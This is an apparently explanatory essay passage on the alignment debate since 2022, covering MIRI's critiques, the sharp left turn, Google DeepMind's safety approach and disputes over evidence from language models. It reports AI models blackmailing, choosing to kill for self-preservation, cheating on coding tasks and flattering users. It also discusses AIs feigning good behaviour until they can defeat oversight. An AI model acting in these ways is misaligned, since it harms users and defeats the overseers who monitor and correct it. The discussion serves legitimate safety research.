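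Nobody could score the readers' answers properly, because MIRI hadn't written its own critique first. In March 2023 Soares published *Deep Deceptiveness*, which links back to the challenge, but by then the other responses were public. In a stricter version of the challenge, MIRI would have written its critique in advance, kept it sealed until the readers had finished, and recruited some readers who didn't already know its arguments.

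The challenge did lead to one small, clear concession. The person who wrote the thirteen points had argued that if there is enough time to solve alignment while everyone uses AI assistants for all kinds of research, then people could solve it without assistants. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because people might be too slow on their own but succeed if assistants sped up alignment research more than the rest of AI development. The author agreed that the claim was false as written and replaced it with three more careful alternatives. In the first, assistants help alignment research much more than other research. In the second, they could help both equally, but OpenAI largely prevents people from using them for research that makes AI more capable. In the third, they help both equally and both kinds of researcher adopt them at similar rates, but there is still enough time to solve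 alignment. The author still doubted all three, but anyone defending OpenAI's plan could now choose which one to argue for.

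## Whether the critiques changed what researchers did

The challenge over OpenAI's plan led one person to correct one claim. Soares and Yudkowsky had hoped for much more. Whether their critiques were productive depends on what counts as productive. A critique could change someone's mind, clarify the disagreement, prompt new work, or lead researchers to move their effort to other problems. Soares cared most about where researchers put their effort, and he complained that too few people were attempting the central problem.

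Changes in what researchers work on are also the hardest of these to trace to a cause. Researchers also change direction when results disappoint them or funders lose interest, so a change after July 2022 doesn't show that the critiques caused it. It is safest to credit the critiques only where the researchers do so themselves. This probably misses some influence, since people forget where they first heard an argument.

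### Whether anyone changed their mind

Readers reported few changes of mind, and most were small. Eli Tyre, a LessWrong user, wrote that a comment in the 2022 discussion had shown him something he had missed. Wentworth "basically" accepted a defence of concrete examples by Christiano, one of Soares's critics. Tyre and Wentworth both learned more from the replies to the survey than from the survey itself.

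Shah, whom Soares had criticised by name, barely changed his view. He now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he still expected ordinary alignment techniques to prevent catastrophic misalignment, and gave several reasons. These reasons support his conclusion much better if they don't share a premise, as is also true of Soares's nine rejections.

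Shah thinks there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, presented this as a minority view and wrote that most people in AI safety expect that outcome unless people make a massive effort. Even if Wiblin is right about the majority, they don't necessarily agree with Soares about where the effort should go.

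LessWrong's annual review gives a rough idea of how a larger group of readers valued the posts. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that members published 5,330 posts that year, and that 168 received the nominations and written review needed to reach the final vote. Voters could give a post one point for being good, four for being important or nine for being extremely important, and could also vote against it. The 333 voters gave 161 posts a positive total, and the results list those posts in order.

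| Post | Place among the 161 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* | 1st |
| Christiano's agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky | 3rd |
| Soares's survey of alignment plans | 14th |
| Soares's post on the sharp left turn | 43rd |
| *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* | 123rd |
| A restatement of the sharp left turn by DeepMind researchers | 157th |

Readers clearly thought the critiques mattered, since the survey came 14th out of more than five thousand posts. But the votes don't measure how many readers agreed with Soares or changed their minds. *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply both finished in the top three, though they contradict each other on many points. A post arguing that human values are an untapped source of evidence about alignment ranked directly after Soares's post on the sharp left turn, which relies on evolution. The voters were also members of a forum that Yudkowsky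 founded, so they may have had more sympathy for MIRI than for the researchers it criticised.

The bottom row is more surprising, because the restatement tried to address Christiano's complaint that the sharp left turn was too vague. Thousands of posts never reached the vote, so its low place doesn't mean that readers disliked it. A commenter on the results also remembered some people saying that they gave many posts one negative point so that their votes would average zero. Still, the voters valued the original argument far more than the restatement.

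### A clearer version of the sharp left turn

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) appeared on 12 August 2022, a month after Soares's survey. It restated the sharp left turn idea as separate claims and proposed mechanisms that could cause such a turn. A second part discussed how well alignment techniques might work against it. Vika, Varma and their colleagues worked at DeepMind, where the alignment team also surveyed its own members' opinions of Yudkowsky's arguments.

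Their first claim is that an AI's capabilities will generalise to many domains, meaning that it will perform well in domains nobody optimised it for during training, without domain-specific tuning. Two narrower versions add that this will happen in many domains at once, and that it will happen abruptly. The second claim is that alignment techniques that worked before will stop working, and the third is that humans will fail to intervene.

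One of the post's authors still endorsed this breakdown in a later review, and said that writing it had helped her understand the threat "better (or at all)". She was a professional alignment researcher, so her remark supports Christiano's complaint that the original was hard to follow. It also shows that someone other than Soares could make the idea more precise.

She suggested improving the post by comparing it with the "consensus threat model", an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe that the DeepMind team had published later in 2022. She thought the sharp left turn was a special case of that model:

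| Claim | Sharp left turn | DeepMind's consensus model |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise to many domains | Yes | Yes |
| They do so in many domains at once | Yes | Not required |
| They do so abruptly | Yes | Not required |
| Alignment techniques stop working | Yes | Probably a weaker version |
| Humans fail to intervene | Yes | Yes |

Someone can therefore expect a catastrophe of the kind the DeepMind team described and still reject the sharp left turn. Soares's case against particular agendas depends on the strong form of the fourth row, because a technique that only becomes less reliable might still be worth developing. If techniques failed gradually as AIs improved, developers would have some chance to notice. The table also separates two questions that people often confused in 2022: whether abilities will jump, and whether alignment will keep up with them.

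One commenter used two ways of training an AI by reward to suggest why alignment might fall behind. In temporal-difference learning, the system updates its estimates of what is valuable after each small step, while with Monte Carlo methods it waits until the end of an episode, such as a whole game. The commenter called the room between corrections "slack" and thought that a system with more of it could drift further from its original goal. If another optimisation process runs inside the first, the drift can compound. Soares's readers had made a similar point about an AI that learns a great deal between training updates. If so, developers might reduce the risk by correcting the system more often. But the comparison holds only if the corrections still work, and the second main claim is that they do not.

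The DeepMind team also studied other accounts of catastrophe. *Threat Model Literature Review*, published alongside the consensus model, assessed their strengths and weaknesses by how well they would help researchers think of alignment projects and choose between them. Soares had wanted researchers to begin with the danger and then ask what would help. The review is a small sign that a team at a leading company was doing something similar, though the team did not need Soares's critique to see that this approach was useful.

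Opponents of the sharp left turn hypothesis also produced new work. In 2023 Pope published a longer argument that evolution provides no evidence for it. The critiques therefore did fairly well by the tests of clarity and new work. They gave other researchers a claim to break into smaller ones, which are easier to dispute than the original metaphor.

### What became of the agendas

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* gives a rough record of where researchers worked in 2022. It listed the equivalent of about two full-time researchers on theorems based on natural abstractions, four to six people in Team Shard, who studied how training gives an AI its values, and about ten people on a single Truthful AI project. It also named Soares's survey among its predecessors, so people were using the survey as a guide to the field as well as a critique of it. But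 the overview's counts mix full-time posts with people who may have spent only part of their time on a project, so they can't confirm Soares's impression of where most working hours went.

Single agendas are easier to follow. In November 2022, ARC published a long paper on "heuristic arguments", explanations that are looser than proofs and that new information can overturn. ARC presented the work as a new approach to ELK, though its timing, four months after the survey, might suggest to an outsider that Soares had persuaded ARC to change course.

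In the vault, the approach would work roughly like this:

1. Developers find an explanation of why the AI normally predicts video of a diamond. The diamond is there, and light from it reaches the camera.
2. The AI considers a new sequence of actions and again predicts video of a diamond.
3. Developers check whether the usual explanation still accounts for the prediction.
4. If it doesn't, they treat the sequence as suspicious, because the AI may be predicting the video that a thief's fake or a doctored camera would produce.

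The check doesn't need a reporter that translates the AI's thoughts into human concepts, so it could avoid part of Soares's objection that those thoughts would become unreadable. His other objection remains, because an AI that gains abilities outside training might change faster than developers can explain it. Christiano left ARC in 2024 to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and ARC continued the research. Theorists elsewhere also worked on ELK, including Friedl and those who proved the impossibility theorem of 2026.

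Wentworth kept working on natural abstractions, with David Lorell. By 2025 they had a theorem about when one mind can translate its concepts into another's. Suppose someone has flipped a biased coin thousands of times. Once you know the bias, seeing one flip doesn't help you predict another. You can also estimate the bias almost as well if you ignore any single flip. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties, such as the bias, a natural latent. They proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the world, and one of them uses a natural latent, the other's internal variables must contain the information needed to recover it.

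This is the sort of result Soares had said would address the right problem. It doesn't yet settle his doubt, because an AI that had advanced beyond human science would not make the same predictions as people, and nobody has shown that concepts such as human welfare are natural latents. Wentworth had begun this line of work years before the survey, so Soares deserves little credit for it.

Interpretability research moved away from the ambitious version Soares had praised. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a network's activity into understandable pieces, after finding that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests. In December the team announced a broader shift, from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving narrower problems on the way to safe AGI and checking progress on tasks with measurable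 results. Its main reasons were disappointing progress and the need for better feedback.

By Soares's standard this looks like a retreat. Nanda's team might answer that an ambitious goal is no use if researchers can't tell whether they are getting closer. Others kept the larger aim. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

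Armstrong and Gorman pursued concept extrapolation through a company, Aligned AI. In 2023 they and their colleagues tested it on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always sits at the far right during training. An ordinary agent may learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and nobody can tell which it learned until the coin moves. Their method looks for several goals that fit the training, as their image classifier was supposed to do with ambiguous labels. They later worked on protecting chatbots from users who try to bypass safeguards. Armstrong had already told Soares that he expected the next insights to come from practical experiments, so he was following a plan he had made before the survey.

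In all four cases, the researchers gave reasons that came from their own agendas. Soares may have influenced people who chose their first project after reading him, but their choices are much harder to trace than those of established researchers. Judging by these agendas, the critiques did worst at changing what researchers did, which was the test Soares cared about most.

### MIRI's own change of course

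The clearest shift in effort was at MIRI, which in 2024 put policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research. That June its agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about this kind of research producing significant results in time.

Two years earlier, Soares had wanted far more people to do this kind of theoretical work. He still thought the same problem mattered. But he had always expected the work to go slowly, and with AI improving quickly, he now expected it to take more time than humanity had left.

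In its communications strategy, MIRI said it would instead try to convince policymakers and their advisers that building misaligned, smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they believed this, and feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any bill to an ineffective compromise. Meanwhile, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, controls on computing power and procedures they would need to halt dangerous AI development. MIRI still wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, once people knew how to do it safely.

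Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic. She declined because other groups were already being cautious, audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and a watered-down message wouldn't win such drastic measures. Researchers had made similar complaints about the tone of the 2022 critiques, but bluntness may suit a public campaign better than a discussion among colleagues. A politician who has never heard of the danger might miss a polite hint, whereas Christiano and Shah already knew what Yudkowsky thought.

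MIRI also planned a short book for the general public, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a longer online reference for the details. MIRI said that discussions with technical readers were still important for "putting ourselves on trial", because only they could hold it to a high enough standard. Barnett made an early attempt to hold it to that standard by demanding testable predictions in a comment on the strategy.

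In his survey, Soares dismissed political agreement, the approach he associated with Critch, as an unachievable way around the hard problem. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, said in 2023 that events had favoured Critch's approach. MIRI's change the following year seems to support Manheim, since MIRI adopted a political goal even more demanding than many it had once doubted.

Soares's two objections to politics need separate answers, however. He could still say that a halt in AI development wouldn't show anyone how to align an AI, though it would give researchers more time to find out. On whether politics can succeed, MIRI called it the most viable path but admitted that it would not be easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soares had once given technical research a 5% chance of success and politics 2%. If he later lowered his estimate for technical research to 1%, he would have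 a good reason to switch without being more optimistic about politics. Manheim's remark would count against Soares only if events had also raised his estimate for politics.

The change weakens one use of Soares's test. By that test, MIRI's new work doesn't address the hard problem, and neither did Critch's. If MIRI can reasonably choose this work because time is short, other researchers can defend an agenda on the similar grounds that it may help people survive long enough to solve the hard problem later.

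### The dispute over Google DeepMind's plan

People were still arguing in 2025 and 2026 about whether researchers were preparing for the right problem. In December 2022, when MIRI invited readers to criticise OpenAI's plan, Rob Bensinger also passed on a challenge from Yudkowsky and Soares, who wanted Anthropic and DeepMind each to make and publish a plan, with several branches if they faced crucial uncertainties. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had one.

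Shah is the corresponding author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work that they couldn't assess alone. In case that fails, developers also monitor the model and restrict its access so that it can do less harm. Interpretability and other techniques are supposed to strengthen both defences, and developers would combine them all in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

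Critics claimed that DeepMind's real plan was to have AIs do its "alignment homework". Shah said on LessWrong, in *rohinmshah's shortform*, that this misdescribed the paper. As far as he remembered, the section on misalignment didn't discuss AI-driven alignment research. Another section mentioned it as a background assumption, saying that if AI greatly accelerated work on capabilities, it could also accelerate work on safety. He also rejected an objection he expected, that nothing else in the paper could work on very powerful AI and so the homework was in effect the whole plan.

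Shah, like Cotton-Barratt in 2022, complained that critics had replaced his work with a plan he hadn't proposed. One commenter made the charge more carefully, arguing that DeepMind would use AI to assist its human researchers, but that developers would end up relying on it heavily because they seemed to have no plan for really dangerous AI. Wentworth had warned that an AI might be smarter than humans but still careless, and produce alignment research that was convincing but wrong. An AI scheming against its developers would be worse.

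Another critic wanted a roadmap for superintelligence. Shah replied that it made no sense to "have a plan" in the way people in AI safety use the phrase, and cited an item in Christiano's 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. His own plan, if he had one, was to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He thought the paper's defences against misalignment, mainly those that aim to align the model, could scale to superintelligence, but he expected surprises.

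The critic said that large projects need roadmaps, and offered odds of ten to one that efforts like the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had them early on. But in Shah's experience, such plans were useful for projects of up to about ten person-years of research, and not for large and complex ones. His remarks to Wiblin suggest why prediction is difficult at an AI company. Developers have to produce a single set of model weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change meant to improve safety can affect the other requirements in unforeseen ways.

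Much of this disagreement disappeared when the critic explained that a roadmap meant a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, even if researchers later discarded all of those solutions. Shah answered that the paper did contain a plan by this standard. They could then have discussed whether its solutions were plausible for superintelligence, but the critic hadn't read the paper. The critic was relying on an AI's summary and asked Shah to quote the relevant passages. Shah found the summary sometimes wrong and sometimes correct but irrelevant. He recommended the paper's ten-page executive summary or its section on misalignment, and predicted that neither would change the critic's mind.

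A reader can reasonably want the author's help with a paper of that length, but has less reason to conclude that the paper lacks something before checking. Shah said that hardly anyone outside DeepMind seemed to care whether the approach was consistent or likely to work, and that some people dismissed it unread because they assumed nothing proposed today could succeed. In 2022 Soares had at least talked to several of the researchers whose plans he paraphrased. The critic in this discussion had a published text available but still argued from a machine-generated paraphrase.

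Another commenter did read it, though only quickly, and made a stronger objection. The commenter said a document counts as a plan only if it deals with the main ways things could go wrong. The section on amplified oversight didn't estimate how likely the research was to fail. It also didn't explain what DeepMind would do if the research failed, or whether it would then be too late for the world to pause AI development.

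Shah agreed with this reading of the document. He almost never called it a plan, and said that someone who claimed DeepMind had no plan would be misleading but not misinformed. He thought people outside AI safety use the word "plan" more loosely. His example was the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which he didn't expect to have a long section on what to do if the United Nations deadlocked.

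The commenter checked and found that the Baruch Plan had no explicit provision for failure, but everyone could guess that its failure would mean a return to the nuclear arms race. In DeepMind's case, the commenter had little idea what would or should happen, and asked how society could decide whether to let the company go ahead without knowing that. This is a good answer to Shah's example. The commenter still noted his objection to the phrase "no plan" and promised to look for a better way to make the point.

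That exchange went better than most of the 2022 exchanges because the commenter named a specific omission in a published text, and the author could confirm it. DeepMind could also satisfy the request by publishing how likely it thinks amplified oversight is to fail and what it would do next. Readers could see the value of that without accepting a theory about superintelligence.

The discussion with the first critic repeated more of the old pattern, including its most important part. Shah expected someone to object that developers get only one try. He accepted a version of this, agreeing that their methods must at some point carry over from AIs that can't take over the world to AIs that can. But he thought the gap between those two kinds of AI was much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3, Google's late-2025 model, and a superintelligence.

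The gap between the first AI that could take over and the last one developers could study safely depends on how smoothly AI improves. Suppose an AI needs 100 points on an invented scale of ability to take over. If each new system gains 5 points, the gap would be at most 5 points. If a sharp left turn carried a system from 95 points to 300 before anyone could intervene, the gap would be 205. Shah can call the gap small because he doesn't expect such a jump, which is also why he set Soares's argument aside in 2022.

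## How each side has read the evidence since 2022

Since 2023, the two sides have argued over what MIRI's theory predicted about the AI systems that companies have built since 2022. Whether those systems support Shah or Soares depends on the answer.

### What language models showed about human values

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answers most ethical questions sensibly and usually does what people mean. Some people asked whether MIRI's researchers should now think alignment easier than they had thought. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, said that they probably should. His argument distinguishes three tasks:

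1. Understanding: the AI has an accurate picture of what people value.
2. Value identification: people have something they can consult that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
3. Motivation: the AI tries to bring about the outcomes that people value.

An AI could know what people value and still lie about it or say nothing. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected AIs to fail at understanding human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people. He argued that anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as a person's, and he thought MIRI used to describe this as hard. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that models would soon answer such questions as reliably as people do.

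Soares said he could only half see the argument. He replied that the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful system optimises for them. Knowing to call for help when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre doesn't provide such a concept. He didn't think ordinary people could name one directly either, though people who were careful enough might do it indirectly, by pointing an AI at whatever they would want after long reflection. He considered choosing a good target less than a fifth of the problem, and thought most of the rest was getting an AI to pursue any target at all.

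Barnett's argument about value identification might hardly affect Soares's pessimism even if it is completely right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If developers have a 50% chance of specifying a good target and a 5% chance of making a powerful AI pursue whatever they specify, their chance of doing both is 2.5%. If GPT-4 raises the first figure to 95%, the chance of both is still only 4.75%, and Soares would still expect failure.

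### What the older texts support

Yudkowsky answered a cruder version of the charge in 2024, in a note on his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay, a person's mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any specified outcome more likely, and asks it to increase the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

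According to the note, people were misrepresenting this story as a claim that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand. Yudkowsky said the story is about how much information must go into a system's preferences. He used 13,333 bits as an example and said any figure between a hundred and a billion would pose roughly the same problem. A system that predicts what people would say about the mother needs that information only in its beliefs. He said that if asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could make such predictions, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

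This is a good answer to people who think MIRI expected stupid superintelligences, but Barnett had said he wasn't one of them. He also used the 2007 essay only for minor points. Most of his evidence came from later MIRI publications, including a 2016 paper on value learning and a 2017 talk, both by Soares, and a 2017 technical agenda. Each of these contains some support for both sides.

| Text | Passage that helps MIRI | Passage that helps Barnett |
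|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay, 2007 | The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anyone | A safe genie has to share all of a person's standards for judging outcomes |
| Soares's paper, 2016 | A machine that understands its designers' intentions may still not act on them | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | Developers must connect the AI correctly to its objective | Designing a good way to learn values is part of the critical work |
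| MIRI's agenda, 2017 | Developers must deliberately build a system to pursue the goals it has worked out | Writing out an operator's full intentions for a machine is implausible, if not impossible |

The left-hand passages show that MIRI had published the distinction between knowing and caring years before GPT-4 appeared, so it didn't invent this part of its reading afterward. The right-hand passages show that MIRI also treated specifying human values as a serious unsolved problem. In his talk, Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because its instructions left out most of what Mickey cared about, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. A current language model would be unlikely to misread Mickey's request that way.

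The agenda weakens Barnett's case in one respect, because it shows that MIRI already thought an AI might learn values from data. It compares values to pictures of cats, which programmers can't define by hand but a system can learn to recognise from examples. GPT-4 came to answer moral questions in roughly this way.

### Understanding came earlier than MIRI expected

Yudkowsky's answer about 2007 concerns superintelligences, which GPT-4 isn't. The surprise was that a system too weak to threaten anyone could make these judgements. Somebody joked in 2010 that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky liked the line enough to want to remember it. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said this changed some of their models of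 AI.

The order matters because an AI has to understand human values before anyone can train it to care about them. If it needs dangerous abilities to understand them, it may kill people before that training can begin. Bensinger described a version of this problem in 2013. He argued that programmers can't simply tell an early AI to adopt good values once it is clever enough to understand them, because they would have to write that instruction in code before the AI could understand what they meant.

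With language models, understanding came first. A commenter who replied to Yudkowsky thought he should acknowledge this change, since developers can now use an AI's understanding as a target for training. The commenter added that this training might produce an AI that cares, one that deceives, or one that is merely detached, so serious danger remained. Barnett's evidence therefore removes one obstacle MIRI had described but leaves the problem of motivation. MIRI didn't predict the change, and Bensinger's admission is a better response to it than Yudkowsky's observation that a superintelligence would obviously have understood.

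Wentworth, defending what he took to be MIRI's view, denied that specifying values and aiming an AI at them are separate problems. He argued that people's answers to moral questions differ from what they value, and that an AI that optimised hard for approving answers would kill everyone. In his view, developers need the AI to have an internal concept of values that matches the human one, in a form that the AI's own search for plans can use as a goal. He thought the same problem would arise with easier targets, such as corrigibility or not killing everyone.

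If Wentworth is right, GPT-4's answers are weak evidence even about value identification, because they don't show whether the model has a usable internal concept. He believed that MIRI's researchers would have found his summary about as accurate in 2016 as in 2023. Barnett answered that nobody could prove what they would have said in 2016. Wentworth also admitted that these ideas are extremely hard to explain and that most of the published arguments compressed them into imperfect analogies, so readers who took the broom analogy literally had some excuse.

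A reviewer on LessWrong thought the whole community had changed its mind between 2007 and 2023 and that many people were reluctant to notice. Another, Seth Herd, called Barnett's post extremely important but badly executed, and blamed its confrontational tone for the lack of progress in the discussion. A year later Barnett agreed that he had been careless with his wording and restated his main point more simply. Around 2015, he said, people who worried about AI often imagined a system that would follow a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme, while language models usually do what their users intended. Soares could accept this description of current models without expecting a superintelligence to behave the same way.

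### Asking for predictions in advance

One of Yudkowsky's critics suggested a charitable interpretation of his theory, that AIs start to misinterpret or disregard people's wishes only at a level of ability far above GPT-4. This would save the theory from refutation, so the critic asked him to say where the level was, and whether either of two observations would contradict him:

- A model matches the top 1% of people on long computer tasks, including remote jobs and plans that take months, generally does what people intend, and lets them shut it down or alter it.
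- AIs automate much of the economy, including science, and develop nanotechnology good enough to make two strawberries that are identical cell by cell. Shops sell the strawberries and everyone is still alive.

The first test is more useful because people could observe such a model before AI became powerful enough to make the strawberries. It would also supply the kind of threshold that Soares left undefined in 2022. A pessimist could still object that a model has a reason to accept shutdown if it expects people to defeat it. But a pessimist who thinks the observation would mean nothing can say so beforehand, which would avoid a later argument about what the theory had predicted.

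Barnett had asked Soares to name a kind of moral thinking that people can do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares answered with a prediction about coming models trained only on text from before 1990, or on text that excludes everything written by people who worry about AI. If someone asked such a model what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect it to think of an indirect answer such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

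Soares deserves credit for making a prediction that could fail, though he said it was only tangentially a test of the relevant ability. Passing would have shown that a model could think originally, but not whether the model was motivated by its own answer. A model might also have failed only because it had too little text to learn from.

The optimists made forecasts too. Early in 2023, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope expected new ways of making AI more capable to cause ordinary engineering problems for alignment, without making existing techniques useless. He also described progress towards general AI as fast but smooth. These predictions were falsifiable, because a sharp left turn would have shown them to be badly wrong. But Soares also expected existing techniques to keep working until the turn, so the fact that they still work fits both views.

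### The argument of "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In their 2025 book, Soares and Yudkowsky claimed that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. In their view, training gives an AI strange preferences that nobody can predict, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream. They argue that once such an AI is powerful enough, it will kill people as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

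Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds AI automation, and opened their reply by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They have a commercial interest in rejecting the book's conclusion, and MIRI's whole campaign depends on people accepting it, so readers have reason to check both sides' claims.

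Barnett and his colleagues asked for a theory that is backed by evidence and makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence. They said it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They complained that the chapter with the main argument for misalignment contains about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but effectively no empirical research on whether current training produces alien motives.

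They found the nearest thing to such evidence in the book's online appendix, where Soares and Yudkowsky listed six kinds of bad behaviour:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote worms.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
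- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide.

Soares and Yudkowsky wrote that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answered that all six are rare and recognisably human (Hitler, for example, was a real person), and concluded that the list fits a theory of human drives better. They also thought the book's theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and wrote that people rarely, if ever, caught the AI systems of late 2025 doing so.

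If the theory predicts plots and people don't find them, that is evidence against the theory, so the theory can't also be untestable. Barnett and his colleagues have a stronger argument if they mean that Soares and Yudkowsky won't say which observations count as evidence. But the prediction about plots came from Barnett and his colleagues, not from Soares, who had already said in 2022 that he expected AIs to look better aligned before the turn.

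Soares therefore said in advance how he would interpret good behaviour. He and Yudkowsky used the six bad cases afterwards. Someone who expects AIs to improve until the turn can still expect some failures before then, but proponents of a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour need to say how much of each they expect.

It is reasonable to learn more from an AI's bad behaviour than from its good behaviour. Soares and Yudkowsky pointed out that companies repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk reveals little about what lies behind it. Developers also try to train out blackmail and flattery, so these are more surprising when they occur. But, as with moral answers, if an incident counts as evidence for a view, the absence of incidents must count against it. Suppose someone is undecided between the view that AIs have alien drives and the view that they are easy to make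 nice, and expects at least one such incident within a year with probability 90% on the first view and 60% on the second. An incident would raise their confidence in the first view from 50% to 60%, while a year without one would lower it to 20%, so the year without incidents would be stronger evidence.

The "human drives" theory is also flexible. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and it would be hard to find a vice that no human has described. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay point by point, cited GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models apparently share, as an example of an alien drive. An opponent could reply that human mystics have long been fond of spirals. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as alien before they could use the next strange behaviour as a test.

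S.K. also doubted that human drives would be much comfort, since humans have committed genocide. Another reader argued similarly in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be disastrous. Someone answered that this argument is different from the book's, and that Barnett and his colleagues could fairly reply to the one Soares and Yudkowsky had published. That is a sound defence of the essay, but it also means that refuting the book's claim about alien preferences wouldn't refute every case for worrying about misaligned AI.

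### Cookies, genes and repeated attempts

Barnett and his colleagues compared the book's treatment of friendly AIs to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, they argued, but nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence. The comparison works because people have often eaten their colleagues' cookies and survived. They have no such record with AIs that would gain from harming them and could get away with it. S.K. said that no known AI could take over or survive without human help, so a failure to try shows little. The two sides disagree about how suspicious to be before any evidence arrives, and the cookie comparison presupposes that suspicion should start low.

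The essay's theoretical argument is that evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. Barnett and his colleagues therefore expected a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. They thought gradient descent resembled the way a brain learns, as Pope had argued in 2022. For example, a child who grows up in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will almost certainly come to think it wrong.

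A commenter on the Forum objected that developers adjust all those parameters through a simple measure of error and a standard update rule, either of which would easily fit into DNA. Developers could in principle exercise finer control than evolution does, but the commenter said that in practice they choose a measure more or less by feel and see what works. This is a good objection to the claim about control, but it doesn't show that AI training will go wrong as evolution did. A simple rule applied directly to behaviour might still be more reliable than one applied to genes.

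The two sides also use "what you train for" in different senses. By S.K.'s account, GPT-4o's training rewarded flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid it. The model learned the behavior its developers rewarded, as Barnett and his colleagues would predict, but this wasn't the behavior the developers wanted, as Soares and Yudkowsky would predict. S.K. mentioned that Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers didn't train it to please people, was among the least likely to encourage users' delusions. This suggests that the choice of rewards matters a great deal, which is encouraging if developers can find out what behavior their rewards produce before it becomes dangerous.

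Barnett and his colleagues expected developers to have time to fix problems as they arose. Companies deployed successive models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, noticed problems and fixed them without any single solution to alignment. Barnett and his colleagues saw no reason for a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist people and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. Microsoft, for example, lies between those extremes, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't easily take over the world. They expected that AIs in a similar position would sometimes resist control and fail, and that developers would be able to learn from those failures.

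LessWrong commenter S.K. accepted that people are gradually learning to align weak models, but said that this doesn't affect the one critical try. An AI may behave well because it knows it can't yet win, so the intermediate stage might look like success. S.K. illustrated this with AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, in which one model's misalignment goes unnoticed until a later model is already working against its developers. The story shows how this might happen, but doesn't establish how likely it is.

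S.K.'s explanation has a consequence that people could check. If AIs wait until they can win, some should misjudge when that is and act too soon. Developers should then see failed attempts before a successful one, provided abilities improve gradually and many such AIs are in use. But they might see none if the first AI to try is already far stronger than people. A pessimist who predicted how many failed attempts to expect would be giving Barnett the kind of prediction he has asked for since 2023.

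### Credit for predicting the failures

Some people have argued that MIRI deserves credit for foreseeing how language models misbehave. A commenter on the Forum disagreed, because researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, had met such failures before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In 2004, other researchers rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track. It learned to reverse slowly by alternating left and right turns, and collected its rewards by going back and forth along one straight section.

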